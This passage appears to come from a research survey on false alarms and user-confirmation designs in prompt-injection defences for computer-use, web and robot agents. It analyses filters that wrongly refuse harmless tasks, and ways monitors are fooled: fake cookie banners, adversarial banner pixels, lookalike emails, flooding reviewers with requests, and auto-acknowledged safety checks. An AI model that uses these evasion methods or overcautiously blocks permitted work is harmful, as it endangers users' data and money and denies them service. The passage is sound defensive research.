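The other check used independent models for a second opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined the DOM and GPT-5 examined the screenshot, both with instructions to look for attacks planted in advertising banners. Foerster and colleagues measured how often these checkers flagged the fake banners in 10 attack runs and raised false alarms on 17 harmless tasks. Narrow instructions limited false alarms but missed other kinds of attack, and broadening them to cover more attacks greatly reduced utility. With only 17 harmless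 tasks, a single false alarm moves the rate by about 6 percentage points, so the direction of this trade-off is more reliable than any exact rate.

A genuine cookie banner has most of the features that would make a pop-up suspicious. It covers part of the page, is unrelated to the user's request, and requires a click before the agent can continue. An attacker only has to copy it. The fake can be identified by who supplied the frame and where the button leads, but neither is visible in an image of the page. Even checking the link may not be enough, because in one version of the attack it leads to a harmless site that redirects the agent to the malicious one.

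If the two banners look identical and a user looking at the same screen has nothing else to go on, the user will approve both equally often, however carefully they study them. Then *a* = 1 − *h*, so *a* + *h* = 1, and in the decision model asking is never the best option at that point.

Real users sometimes know more than the screenshot shows. Someone who has used a railway's website for years may remember its cookie notice, or know that they accepted it last week and shouldn't be seeing it again. Most people, though, would have very little information for answering "Is this banner genuine?" beside a picture of the banner. Showing the button's destination would help many of them, at least against attacks that lead directly to the malicious site.

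*MirrorGuard* excludes phishing websites from one of its tests because the pages were copies of legitimate sites that differed only in their address. The paper argues that penalising agents for interacting with these pages would produce too many false positives. This is reasonable for a test of visual judgement, but it removes the cases in which a filter or a user is most likely to be wrong.

### Computer-use agents

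*MirrorGuard* reports false refusals per task for agents that operate a whole desktop. The researchers ran six agents on 39 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. GuardAgent, which ends the run when its check fails, wrongly refused 22.22 per cent of tasks on average, while the MirrorGuard system refused 5.13 per cent.

The test has 39 tasks, so each refusal adds 2.56 percentage points to the refusal rate. MirrorGuard refused zero to three tasks per agent and GuardAgent refused five to twelve, so the difference between them is fairly clear despite the small test. The rates for individual agents are too coarse to compare closely.

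A third defence, Think Twice, refused 62.39 per cent of tasks. Its developers had trained it on agents that call software tools through text. Like GuardAgent, it received written descriptions of the screen instead of the screen itself. *MirrorGuard* suggests that these descriptions lose detail and that filters become overcautious when what remains is ambiguous.

The researchers counted refusals instead of completed tasks because the agents completed so few. One agent had a published success rate of only about 4.4 per cent under the benchmark's 15-step limit, so most of the tasks that the filters refused would probably have failed anyway. A false refusal rate of 22.22 per cent therefore can't be read as a 22-point loss of utility.

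### Household robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both false alarms and completed tasks, but on simulated household robots. The filters guard against *jailbreaks*, instructions that a malicious user words to get past a model's safety training. Indirect prompt injection is a different threat, but stopping a harmless task has much the same effect in both cases.

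The researchers gave the robots 300 safe instructions and measured the share that each filter wrongly intercepted. Without a filter, a robot that used DeepSeek-V3.2 for planning completed 61.87 per cent of the tasks. When EMBGuard checked the text of the robot's plans, it intercepted 26.76 per cent of the instructions, and completion fell to 45.15 per cent.

That drop is almost exactly what a hard stop should produce. If false alarms are equally common in achievable and unachievable tasks, completion should fall to 61.87 × (1 − 0.2676), or about 45.3 per cent. When EMBGuard also received an image from the robot's camera, its false positive rate was 18.12 per cent. The same calculation predicts 50.7 per cent completion for that setup, and the measured figure was 50.67. In this test, the share of achievable tasks lost roughly equalled the false positive rate per task.

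The image made EMBGuard more lenient towards both safe and dangerous plans, rather than better at telling them apart. The share of attacks in which it never intervened rose from 40.29 to 69.37 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many harmless household objects in the picture outweigh the warning signs in the text.

The false alarm rate also depends on the stage at which a filter checks. Llama Guard 3 wrongly intercepted 2.68 per cent of safe instructions when it checked the instruction, and 18.39 per cent when it checked the resulting plan. The rate was probably higher for plans because they break a harmless request into low-level actions that sound riskier out of context. Filters that check a computer agent's clicks and commands may have the same weakness.

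RoboSafe, which checks every action before the robot carries it out, gave the strongest protection against the attacks. It also intercepted 74.92 per cent of safe instructions, and the share the robot completed fell to 20.74 per cent. When GPT-4o did the planning instead, RoboSafe intercepted 91 per cent of safe instructions and the robot completed 11.33 per cent.

### Comparing rates with different units

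The table lists the main results and their units. Where a row gives two rates, the first is for the screenshot-only agent and the second is for the agent that also received a list of clickable elements.

| Filter | Source | Unit | Harmless cases flagged | Change in completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2b | Cao and colleagues | Step | 0.25% | −0.25 points |
| WebAgentGuard-8b | Cao and colleagues | Step | 13.12% | −7.88 points |
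| WARD-2b, retrained | Zhang and colleagues | Pop-up page or run on it | 38.9%, 76.7% | No figure |
| DeAction | Zhang and colleagues | Run | 8.3%, 71.7% | No figure |
| MirrorGuard | *MirrorGuard* | Task | 5.13% | No figure |
| GuardAgent | *MirrorGuard* | Task | 22.22% | No figure |
| EMBGuard, text only | Wang and colleagues | Instruction | 26.76% | −16.72 points |
| RoboSafe | Wang and colleagues | Instruction | 74.92% | −41.13 points |

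WebAgentGuard-8b's false-alarm rate is measured per step, so although it is half of EMBGuard's 26.76 per cent per task, the two figures are not directly comparable. WebAgentGuard-8b's rate is equivalent to about 74 per cent per run, which is close to RoboSafe's rate. EMBGuard's rate would correspond to only about 3.2 per cent per step over a run of nine and a half steps. The conversion is rough, but comparing the rates without it would put the filters in the wrong order.

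### How many alarms turn out to be false

Yan and colleagues measured the share of alarms that were false, whereas the rates so far measure how often harmless activity raised an alarm. They collected 510 alarms from four combinations of safety monitor and dataset, and treated an alarm as false if the ground-truth label for the whole run was safe. By that measure, between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of the alarms were false.

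This false-alarm share would be higher in everyday use, where unsafe runs are rarer. Suppose half the runs in such a test were unsafe, compared with one in 1,000 in everyday use. If the monitors' error rates stayed the same, even the best of the four settings would have a false-alarm share of about 99.8 per cent in everyday use. The measured range is better as evidence that today's monitors flag many safe runs than as a forecast of what users would see.

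Yan and colleagues also built a method that ranks alarms so that a human auditor sees the most likely false alarms first. It learns from a small set of runs that people have verified as safe and a set of unlabelled alarms. The monitor accepted the verified runs, but the method has to find safe runs that the monitor rejected, so a simple classifier would learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

To avoid this, the method shifts the verified examples towards the boundary between runs that raise alarms and runs that don't, and is more lenient with alarms that could plausibly be false. Several models trained this way produce rankings, and a final model learns the order those rankings tend to share. The method then adjusts this order based on how similar the alarms are to known safe runs and to each other.

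The method had an average AUPRC of 0.6444, where a score of 1 means that every false alarm ranks above every real one. A random order scores about the same as the share of false alarms, here between 0.39 and 0.58. The ranking is therefore better than chance, but it still mixes in many real alarms. When auditors could review only 5 per cent of the alarms, the method found 33.3 per cent more false ones than the strongest comparable method. That is at most six more false alarms, because 5 per cent of 510 is about 25.

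That may be good enough for deciding what an auditor should read first, but not for dismissing alarms automatically, and Yan and colleagues' method leaves every alarm in place. The method also ranks recorded runs, whereas an agent waiting at a cookie banner needs an answer about its current step.

### Reducing false alarms before asking the user

A developer can send each flagged step to a second check and interrupt the user only if that check also flags it. In the decision model, the second check works like a user, with its own *a* and *h*. Suppose the earlier filter, with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02, is followed by a second check that clears 80 per cent of false alarms but also 10 per cent of real ones. Under a hard stop, the share of harmless 50-step runs that survive would rise from 36 to 82 per cent. With one harmful step in 1,000, the number of false alarms for each real one would fall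 from about 22 to 5. The share of attacks that get through would rise from 10 to 19 per cent, the same as with a user who refuses nine in ten harmful steps.

Those figures depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Foerster and colleagues used independent models partly because an image altered to deceive one model often fails to deceive another. They were still able to alter the pixels of an advertising banner so that the attack got past the checkers, even when the checkers were set to prioritise security and accept many false positives. Two models that look at the same picture of a convincing fake may well make the same mistake. Asking the user about the steps they still flag won't catch the attacks they have already cleared.

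A filter can also intervene without ending the run. MirrorGuard rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent chooses an action. If the agent plans to delete a file, MirrorGuard may change the reasoning so that the agent inspects the contents first, and the agent can go ahead if the file proves harmless. *MirrorGuard* reports that, with one tested agent, UI-TARS, this cut the rate of unsafe behaviour on one benchmark from 66.5 to 13.0 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent under GuardAgent. An intervention that only adds a step doesn't count as a false refusal, so the 5.13 per cent false-refusal rate doesn't include the time spent on needless checks.

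RoboSafe also lets the robot try a different action after a flag, and its results show roughly how often the robot then completes the task. With GPT-4o as planner, RoboSafe flagged 273 of the 300 safe instructions, but the robot still completed 34 tasks, so at least seven succeeded after a false alarm. If false alarms were equally likely on achievable and unachievable tasks, the robot completed about one in ten of the achievable tasks that RoboSafe interrupted. The figure is similar with DeepSeek-V3.2.

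That corresponds to a *g* of about 0.1 in the decision model, far below the 0.8 at which deny-and-continue did better than asking. RoboSafe is an extreme case, because the robot's new plan has to pass the same oversensitive checks as the old one.

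## Benchmark tests with a simulated user

When RoboSafe wrongly stopped a household robot, the robot rarely found another way to finish its task. An agent in that position needs someone to clear the false alarm. In benchmark tests, researchers usually simulate this person with a few lines of code, which may approve everything, answer every question correctly, or make mistakes at a set rate.

The most useful experiment would run the same harmless tasks with no filter, with a hard stop, and with a user who checks each flagged step. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for computer-use agents, comes fairly close. Stopping every flagged run cut the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3 to 72.3 per cent, and handing flagged runs over avoided the loss. *CURA*'s threshold flags 10 per cent of successful runs, which would produce almost exactly this drop, since 80.3 × 0.9 is about 72.3.

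However, CURA's alarms warn that the agent is failing at its task, not that someone is attacking it. Wrongly dismissing such an alarm wastes some work, but a user who approves a prompt injection may lose money. The false alarm rate also tripled when the same threshold was applied to new conditions. At a rate of 30 per cent, by the same arithmetic, the agent would solve only about 56 per cent of tasks.

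### Asking only about untrusted data

Kolluri and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for a defence against prompt injection. Their check uses *information-flow control*, which attaches labels to every piece of data and passes them on to whatever the agent derives from it. One label records whether the data is trusted, and anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Another label lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

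An action with consequences, such as a payment, then needs the user's approval unless the agent decided on it without having read untrusted data. An action that sends data to someone can also run without approval if every recipient is entitled to read that data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in their latest email. The account number is untrusted because it comes from the email, so the user must approve the payment. A genuine invoice triggers the same approval request as a forged one, because the check depends on where the number came from, not whether it seems suspicious. This is still a filter-triggered confirmation, since the user is asked only when the check fails. But here a flag means that an outsider could have influenced the action.

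Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use, and Kolluri and colleagues build on FIDES. Both CaMeL and FIDES apply such labels, and both give untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools rather than to the planning model. As CaMeL runs its fixed plan, it tracks the origin of every value and blocks any consequential action that would use an untrusted value, unless the policy permits the action or a human approves it.

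FIDES plans one action at a time. It stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to other tools without reading them. If the planner has to read the text to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted. Opening one email needlessly can therefore lead to a series of approval requests.

Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, PRUDENTIA, reduces these requests by telling the planner what the rules are. Before opening a variable, the planner must write down why it needs the contents and what actions will follow. If those actions have consequences, it can ask the user to vouch for the data once instead of approving each action separately; otherwise it needn't ask. In one example, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. PRUDENTIA read both the calendar and the email without asking,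 because it would only show the user the result.

### Counting completed tasks by the number of questions

Kolluri and colleagues' completion measure starts from the actions in a run that fail the policy check. For *n* harmless tasks, let *v*ᵢ be the number of such actions in run *i*. Then

TCR@*k* = (number of runs that complete their task with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

They also report the total of *v*ᵢ over all completed runs, which is the number of questions the user would have had to answer in those runs.

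Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four of them, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fifth after six. TCR@0 is 2/5, or 40 per cent. TCR@1 and TCR@2 are both 60 per cent. TCR@3 is 80 per cent, and allowing more questions doesn't raise it. The total number of questions is 4, because the six in the failed run don't count.

The researchers leave failed runs out of the total because a user would probably refuse some requests and give up once the agent stopped making progress. But they observed that the agent kept trying forbidden actions in most of these runs. A real user would have to answer at least a few questions before giving up, so the total understates how much the agent would interrupt users.

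The tests covered four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The table gives the results with GPT-5. The basic agent asks the user about every consequential action, while the "basic with labels" agent asks only when the check fails.

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | Unlimited questions | Questions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
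| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two rows compare the three cases. With no filter, the basic agent would complete 72.3 per cent of the tasks. A hard stop on every failed label check would reduce this to 43.4 per cent. A simulated user who approves every flagged action would necessarily bring it back to 72.3 per cent, because the agent would take the same actions as it does with no filter.

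PRUDENTIA's better planning let it complete 72.7 per cent of the tasks without asking the user anything, which matched the basic agent with unlimited approvals. When allowed one question per task, PRUDENTIA recovered nearly all the remaining tasks. It asked about one question for every 11 completed tasks, compared with about one for every two under FIDES.

The results depend on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed only 61.4 per cent of the tasks even when it could ask unlimited questions, compared with 72.2 per cent for the basic agent. It also asked three times as many questions as FIDES, although FIDES completed fewer tasks. A banking task with GPT-4o cost about 3.9 US cents on average under PRUDENTIA and 1.5 under FIDES, a difference Kolluri and colleagues broadly attribute to the extra planning.

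PRUDENTIA asked no questions on WASP, a benchmark where browser agents comment on posts or upvote them, and no attack succeeded. Those tasks suit PRUDENTIA unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

TCR@0 also makes a hard stop look slightly closer to deny-and-continue than it is. The researchers let every run continue and counted the failed checks afterwards, so a run with one failed check counts as incomplete at *k* = 0. An agent told of the refusal during the run might have found another way to complete the task.

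### What a perfect user leaves out

In the decision model's terms, Kolluri and colleagues' simulated user has *a* = 1 and *h* = 1, so completion with unlimited questions is an upper bound on what asking can recover. Their finding that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo depends partly on the assumption that a human would review and stop any consequential action that came from an injection.

The number of questions is a more solid result, because it depends on the agent's behaviour and the policy. It would change if the user refused some requests, but it gives developers a reasonable first estimate of how often the agent would interrupt users. The count doesn't reflect how long each question takes to answer, so approving a payment to a familiar landlord counts the same as vouching for a long email from a stranger.

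An oracle user also needs no information from the dialog. Asked whether a cookie banner is genuine, it answers correctly because the researcher has already recorded which pages contain attacks. The score would be the same whether the dialog fully explained the banner's origin or showed only the word "Continue?". Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these dialogs to future work, and suggest showing the user the labels and the source of the data.

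### Why computer-use agents fall back on the user

Label policies work best when an action has a clear meaning, such as sending an email to a particular recipient or paying a particular amount. A rule has little to check in a click at a pair of coordinates, so Foerster and colleagues left CaMeL's data policies out of their computer-use version. False information on the screen, such as a fake cookie banner, could therefore still mislead the agent.

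*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes two systems that restrict the quarantined model to narrow types of answer: the computer-use version of CaMeL and a related system that masks untrusted parts of web pages. When a task needs a richer value from the screen, both ask the user to confirm it. Even narrow types give limited protection, because an attacker can replace one package name with another, and a false yes or no can send the plan down the wrong branch.

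Foerster and colleagues mention that the user could instead approve the plan before it runs. The user would then get one question per task, while still at the computer. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Few users would read that carefully. Approving the plan also wouldn't stop a fake cookie banner, because dismissing cookie banners is a legitimate part of the plan.

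### Checking a value against trusted sources

Seip and colleagues built an agent called SA-CUA that checks untrusted values without asking the user during the task. It first masks all the content of every page or document, then reveals the parts that its rules classify as editable only by the site's operator. The planner sees this partly masked screen, while a quarantined model sees the unmasked screen.

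Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The quarantined model reads the name, but the planner receives only a placeholder. A component that hasn't seen the name uses trusted sources to work out what to expect. Here, the source could be the planner's own knowledge of Python packages. A fixed comparison then checks the name against that expectation. If the name matches, it becomes trusted and the agent can install the package. Otherwise the name stays hidden and the agent can't use it.

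An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value of their choosing past it. Asking another language model whether the name is right would be weaker, because an attacker could write a "name" containing text that persuades the model to accept it. Because different values need different evidence, SA-CUA checks an email recipient against the user's contact book, but breaks a shell command into parts and checks each one.

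The user still has to list trusted websites and contacts beforehand, and clarify any task that a classifier returns as too vague to check, such as "follow the instructions on screen". These requests are easier to answer than a warning about a suspicious banner because they concern what the user wants.

The table shows the results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

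| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (65 tasks): completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Planted instructions: attacks successful | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped values (78 tasks): completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Swapped values: attacks successful | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless web tasks (99): completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |
| Harmless desktop tasks (36): completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |

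The difference between 86.2 and 18.5 per cent doesn't show that SA-CUA does better than asking the user, because Seip and colleagues report no separate run in which a user confirmed values for CaMeL. They also built SA-CUA's checks with the attack tasks in mind, which may be why it does much better on those tasks than on the harmless sets.

On those harmless sets, SA-CUA completed only a little over half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of the tasks require acting on information that no trusted source can confirm. If the user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, for example, the seller's page may be the only evidence that a laptop has it. Seip and colleagues say that SA-CUA could complete such tasks only by giving up its guarantee or asking the user. Asking a perfect user might therefore recover up to 40 percentage points on the web tasks. The real figure is probably lower,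 because SA-CUA also masks 62 to 77 per cent of the trusted elements on the screen, which may cause some of the failures.

The zero attack success rate holds only under a threat model in which attackers can write posts, messages, reviews and emails but can't compromise a trusted site. SA-CUA treats GitHub as a reference source even though anyone can publish there. It also doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing private information.

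SA-CUA exempts cookie banners and reveals one if its identifier matches a known consent platform, on the assumption that an attacker can't set such an identifier. The HTML5 adverts that Foerster and colleagues tested replaced the advertising frame with a cookie frame, so a fake banner might exploit the exemption. Seip and colleagues' attack tasks use forums, code repositories, file sharing, chat and email, and don't test the exemption.

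They also tried ten of their harder attacks on Anthropic's models with the default safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Two worked on Claude Sonnet 5, both emails from a lookalike address. Ten tasks are too few to tell how often attacks would work on Opus 5. If each had a 10 per cent chance of working, all ten would still fail about 35 per cent of the time.

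### Counting a review as a successful defence

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested prompt injection on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access, and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The agent was OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a defence, 27.2 per cent of 169 attacks succeeded.

The defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for patterns typical of injections. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or pauses it for human review. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments and whether the session has handled untrusted data. With both layers active, the attack success rate fell to zero.

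On 123 harmless tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The gate sent eight calls (0.89 per cent) to review and blocked one (0.11 per cent). Since the tasks were harmless, all nine were false alarms. Stopping at every false alarm would have ended at most nine tasks, about 7 per cent, and asking the user could have saved at most eight of them. The user would get about one question every 15 tasks, which is a light burden.

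The review rate counts questions, so it doesn't depend on how anyone answered them, but the attack result does. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as intercepted when the gate sends it to review, which in effect assumes that the reviewer refuses every harmful call. If many of the roughly 46 attacks that had previously succeeded went to review, a user who approved them all could bring the success rate back towards 27 per cent.

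Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the rules to their own attacks. Seven custom rules protect resources such as wallet credentials, but they don't cover many of the tools in the harmless tasks. A company with more sensitive systems would need more rules, and its users would probably get more questions.

### Simulated users who make mistakes

Some researchers give the simulated user weaknesses. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approval screens, simulates a careless user who approves 30 per cent of requests without reading them. A second becomes more likely to approve as the number of questions grows, and a third believes the agent's explanation whenever the screen shows one. In the decision model, the careless user has an *h* of at most 0.7, so with a filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful steps, at least 37 per cent of attacks would get through.

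*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) compares an ordinary approval dialog with one that shows what an action will really do. The simulated user of the ordinary dialog refuses only if the summary contains an alarming word, such as "delete" or "pay", that was not in the original task, so an attacker can fool it with a harmless-looking label. The simulated user of the new dialog sees the true description and refuses every high-risk action. Under these assumptions, the new dialog is bound to win. The test can show that the software delivers the right information, but not that people would read it.

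The most detailed simulation is by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. Their reviewer refuses a harmful action with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵐ.

*L* is the average number of questions per harmless task, and represents general fatigue. *m* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier questions in the same run, and represents the effect of pestering. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless actions, so *a* is 0.98.

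With 0.6 questions per harmless task, *h* starts at 0.74 and drops to 0.51 after five earlier requests and 0.36 after ten. An attacker who sends five requests would get at least one approved about 89 per cent of the time. Even a reviewer who never tired and caught 90 per cent of harmful requests would approve at least one out of 20 about 88 per cent of the time.

All the numbers in the fatigue formula are assumptions, and Aljumaily and colleagues have not tested it on people. They made a similar assumption about language models, that a stronger attack makes a model more likely to obey, but their results on a small open model contradicted it.

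### Floods of requests and approval budgets

The simulation has 13 tasks and scores harm from 0 to 10, depending mainly on which tool an attacker manages to use. One attacker adapts over up to 25 attempts. The worst case is a compromised model that always obeys the attacker, tries every attack in the library and floods the reviewer with requests. The table shows how often each attacker succeeds. The strict monitor is a set of fixed rules that permits only the actions needed for the user's request. The allow-list restricts which tools the agent may use but not how it uses them.

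| Defence | Adaptive attacker succeeds | Compromised model succeeds | Average harm, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Reviewer only | 64% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Allow-list and reviewer | 53% | 75% | 5.92 |
| Strict monitor only | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Strict monitor and reviewer | 3% | 9% | 0.26 |

In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the reviewer alone cuts the adaptive attacker's success rate from 100 to 64 per cent, but achieves nothing against the compromised model. Their conclusion that a human layer helps only behind a deterministic monitor is therefore true only of the compromised model. The results better support the conclusion that a reviewer can reduce the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee protection against someone who keeps asking.

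With the strict monitor in place, having the reviewer check only the most dangerous actions changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked all the harmful ones. The improvement came from reviewing less dangerous actions taken after the agent had read untrusted data. For instance, an attacker could get the agent to put false figures in a report it was allowed to write. A person can sometimes judge whether a report is true, which fixed rules can't do. Reviewing these actions added 0.57 questions per harmless task and lowered completion by less than one percentage point.

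The monitor performs well partly because its list of permitted actions is the same one the researchers use to score attacks. When they randomly removed an average of 20 per cent of the rules, average harm with the monitor alone rose from 0.69 to 1.62. Adding the reviewer reduced it to 0.80. Real policies will have gaps, so a reviewer may be more useful in practice than the main results suggest.

The researchers also tested an *approval budget*, a fixed limit on requests per run, after which the system refuses automatically. The next table shows its effect when the reviewer is the only defence against the compromised model. An action is severe if its harm score is at least 8.

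| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Average harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% |

A budget of two requests would prevent most of the severe actions while barely affecting harmless tasks. That small effect depends on the tasks being short, at one to three actions before any extra steps. An agent that runs for 50 steps could use up the same budget on false alarms, and every later flag would then become a hard stop. An attacker could also exhaust the budget on purpose so that the system refuses the user's own requests. The completion figures come from runs without an attack, so they don't include tasks lost this way.

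## How shipped agents ask: evidence from product documents

In the simulations, every question reached a reviewer who answered it, but shipped products don't guarantee that. A flag may open a dialog with two buttons, or it may arrive as a line of data that a developer's program can answer without showing it to anyone. Product documents are good evidence of what happens after a flag, but weaker evidence of how well the process works, because nearly all the performance figures come from companies testing their own products.

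### Operator in 2025

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 with both routine prompts and an injection monitor. In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that needed it. OpenAI repeated the test when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May, and reported that the rate rose to 94 per cent overall and 100 per cent for financial transactions (OpenAI, 2025).

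These figures measure how often Operator asked when it should have. An agent that asked before every click would have scored 100 per cent, and OpenAI published no figure for how often Operator asked needlessly.

OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical prompts and found 13 errors. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. Operator asked for confirmation in almost the same share of cases, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake when asked.

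On some websites, such as email services, Operator used *watch mode*, which paused the run when the user became inactive or left the page. The notice named the site, warned that it handled sensitive data, and offered two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". Watch mode could confirm that the user was present but not that they were reading. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions altogether, much as the decision model blocks a large transfer when the user is careless.

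When the injection monitor paused a run, the user saw a warning and could proceed or keep the task paused. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a system. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false positive rate of 0.34 per cent. If errors were independent, a run of 50 screens would have about a 15 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping that many runs outright would be a serious loss, but asking the user to press a button is a small interruption.

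OpenAI reported 90 per cent precision for the monitor, but precision would be much lower in everyday use. Pooling the 76 real alarms with the 46 false ones lowers it to 62 per cent. If one screen in 1,000 were harmful, it would be about 23 per cent.

The recall figure may also be too high. OpenAI raised it from 79 to 99 per cent in one day after red-teamers found new attacks. This shows the company could update the monitor quickly, but the test may have included attacks that OpenAI had just tuned the monitor to catch.

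The o3 version kept the same monitor, which OpenAI called the primary layer of defence against injections. Without the monitor, injections still worked on the model in 20 per cent of 31 test scenarios, down from 23 per cent. OpenAI had picked those scenarios because older versions of the model had been vulnerable to them.

### Pending safety checks

In March 2025, OpenAI extended Operator's injection and sensitive-site checks to its API, which lets other developers' programs use its models. The developer of each application that uses the API decides what its users see, whereas OpenAI made that decision for Operator.

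Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* describes the exchange in detail for the original preview model:

1. The application sends the latest screenshot and, optionally, the address of the current page.
2. The system searches the screenshot for instructions that might change the model's behaviour. If it has the address, it also checks whether the site is relevant to the conversation and whether it is sensitive.
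3. The model returns its next action, such as a left click at certain coordinates. If a check has found something, the action comes with a list called `pending_safety_checks`. Each entry has an identifier, a code such as `malicious_instructions`, and a message.
4. The application shows the warning to a person, or doesn't.
5. To continue, the application carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, with the same entries copied into a field called `acknowledged_safety_checks`.

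The message for `malicious_instructions` begins: "We've detected instructions that may cause your application to perform malicious or unauthorized actions." The user might see this if a filter flagged the cookie banner in the ticket example. The message doesn't mention a banner or include the suspicious text. It also uses the phrase "your application", which makes sense to a developer but not to someone buying a train ticket.

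Microsoft's sample program prints the code and the message and asks the person whether to proceed. Typing "y" acknowledges all the pending checks at once, and any other answer ends the run. The program prints the coordinates of a click only when it carries the click out, so the person must answer before seeing exactly what they are approving.

Microsoft advises developers to pass every pending check to the end user. But the exchange can't enforce this. An acknowledgement contains only data that the application already has, so a program can copy the entries back without asking the user. *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem*, a page in the reference for OpenAI's Java library, accurately describes the returned checks as acknowledged "by the developer".

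Some programs answer the checks themselves. Steel, a company that provides browsers for agents, offers starter code in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*. The code acknowledges every check automatically, and Steel tells developers to change that setting and require human approval before using the code in production. If a developer forgets, the filter still works but nobody sees its warnings. In the decision model, this is a user with *a* = 1 and *h* = 0.

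The exchange gives developers a reason to automate the answer. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, someone automating a Windows computer reported that the API sometimes rejected their requests because of an unacknowledged check. They asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it and continue, and the simplest way to do that is to acknowledge every check.

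The error also arrives too late to stop the flagged action, which only the application can do. The application sends its acknowledgement with the screenshot taken after the action, so if it ignores the list of pending checks, it will already have acted by the time the API rejects its next request. That rejection can stop only the rest of the run.

Routine prompts are separate from safety checks. In *How to Acknowledge "Confirming action with user"*, another developer reported that the model wrote that it was confirming an action with the user, but the list of pending checks was empty. The developer found no field for the answer, and repeating the request ended the task. An application that can handle only safety checks may therefore get stuck on a routine prompt.

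### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI has deprecated the preview model, but *Class ResponseComputerToolCall*, also from the Java reference, still lists pending checks as part of each computer call. According to OpenAI's current guide, the sample program stops by default when a check is pending, and developers should add a human approval step only if their application can handle one. Microsoft's older sample prompts the user instead.

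The preview model returned one action per call, but the current tool can return several, such as clicking a search field and then typing in it. Since the checks are attached to the call, one acknowledgement may approve every action in it.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different method: the model writes a short program to operate the browser or desktop. The application receives this program as an ordinary function call, and OpenAI's example loop has no step for pending safety checks, so protection seems to depend mainly on the model and the developer's own rules. One of OpenAI's samples prints each program and runs it only if a person types "yes". Otherwise the model is told that the user declined and can try something else. OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration, and few people would want to review code so often.

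In its integration guide, OpenAI sorts actions by how much say the user should have:

- The user must take over to finish changing a password or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a payment, installs downloaded software or solves a CAPTCHA, among other things.
- Permission in the original request is enough for actions such as logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file or accepting a browser permission prompt.

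These are routine permission prompts. OpenAI also wants the model to ask the user when something on the screen looks like phishing, an injection or an unexpected warning. Its suggested instructions are to stop, explain what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. That explanation would give the user more information than the fixed `malicious_instructions` message, but only if the model recognises the attack.

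OpenAI advises that an agent do as much safe work as it can before asking the user, then pause just before the risky action and explain the action, the risk and how it will use any data. A late question is easier to answer because the user can judge a particular payment instead of a vague plan, but the user is more likely to have left the computer by then. If the user refuses, the application should tell the model what did and didn't run before asking it to continue. This matters most when a batch has stopped halfway, since the model might otherwise repeat a completed step or assume that one that didn't run had succeeded.

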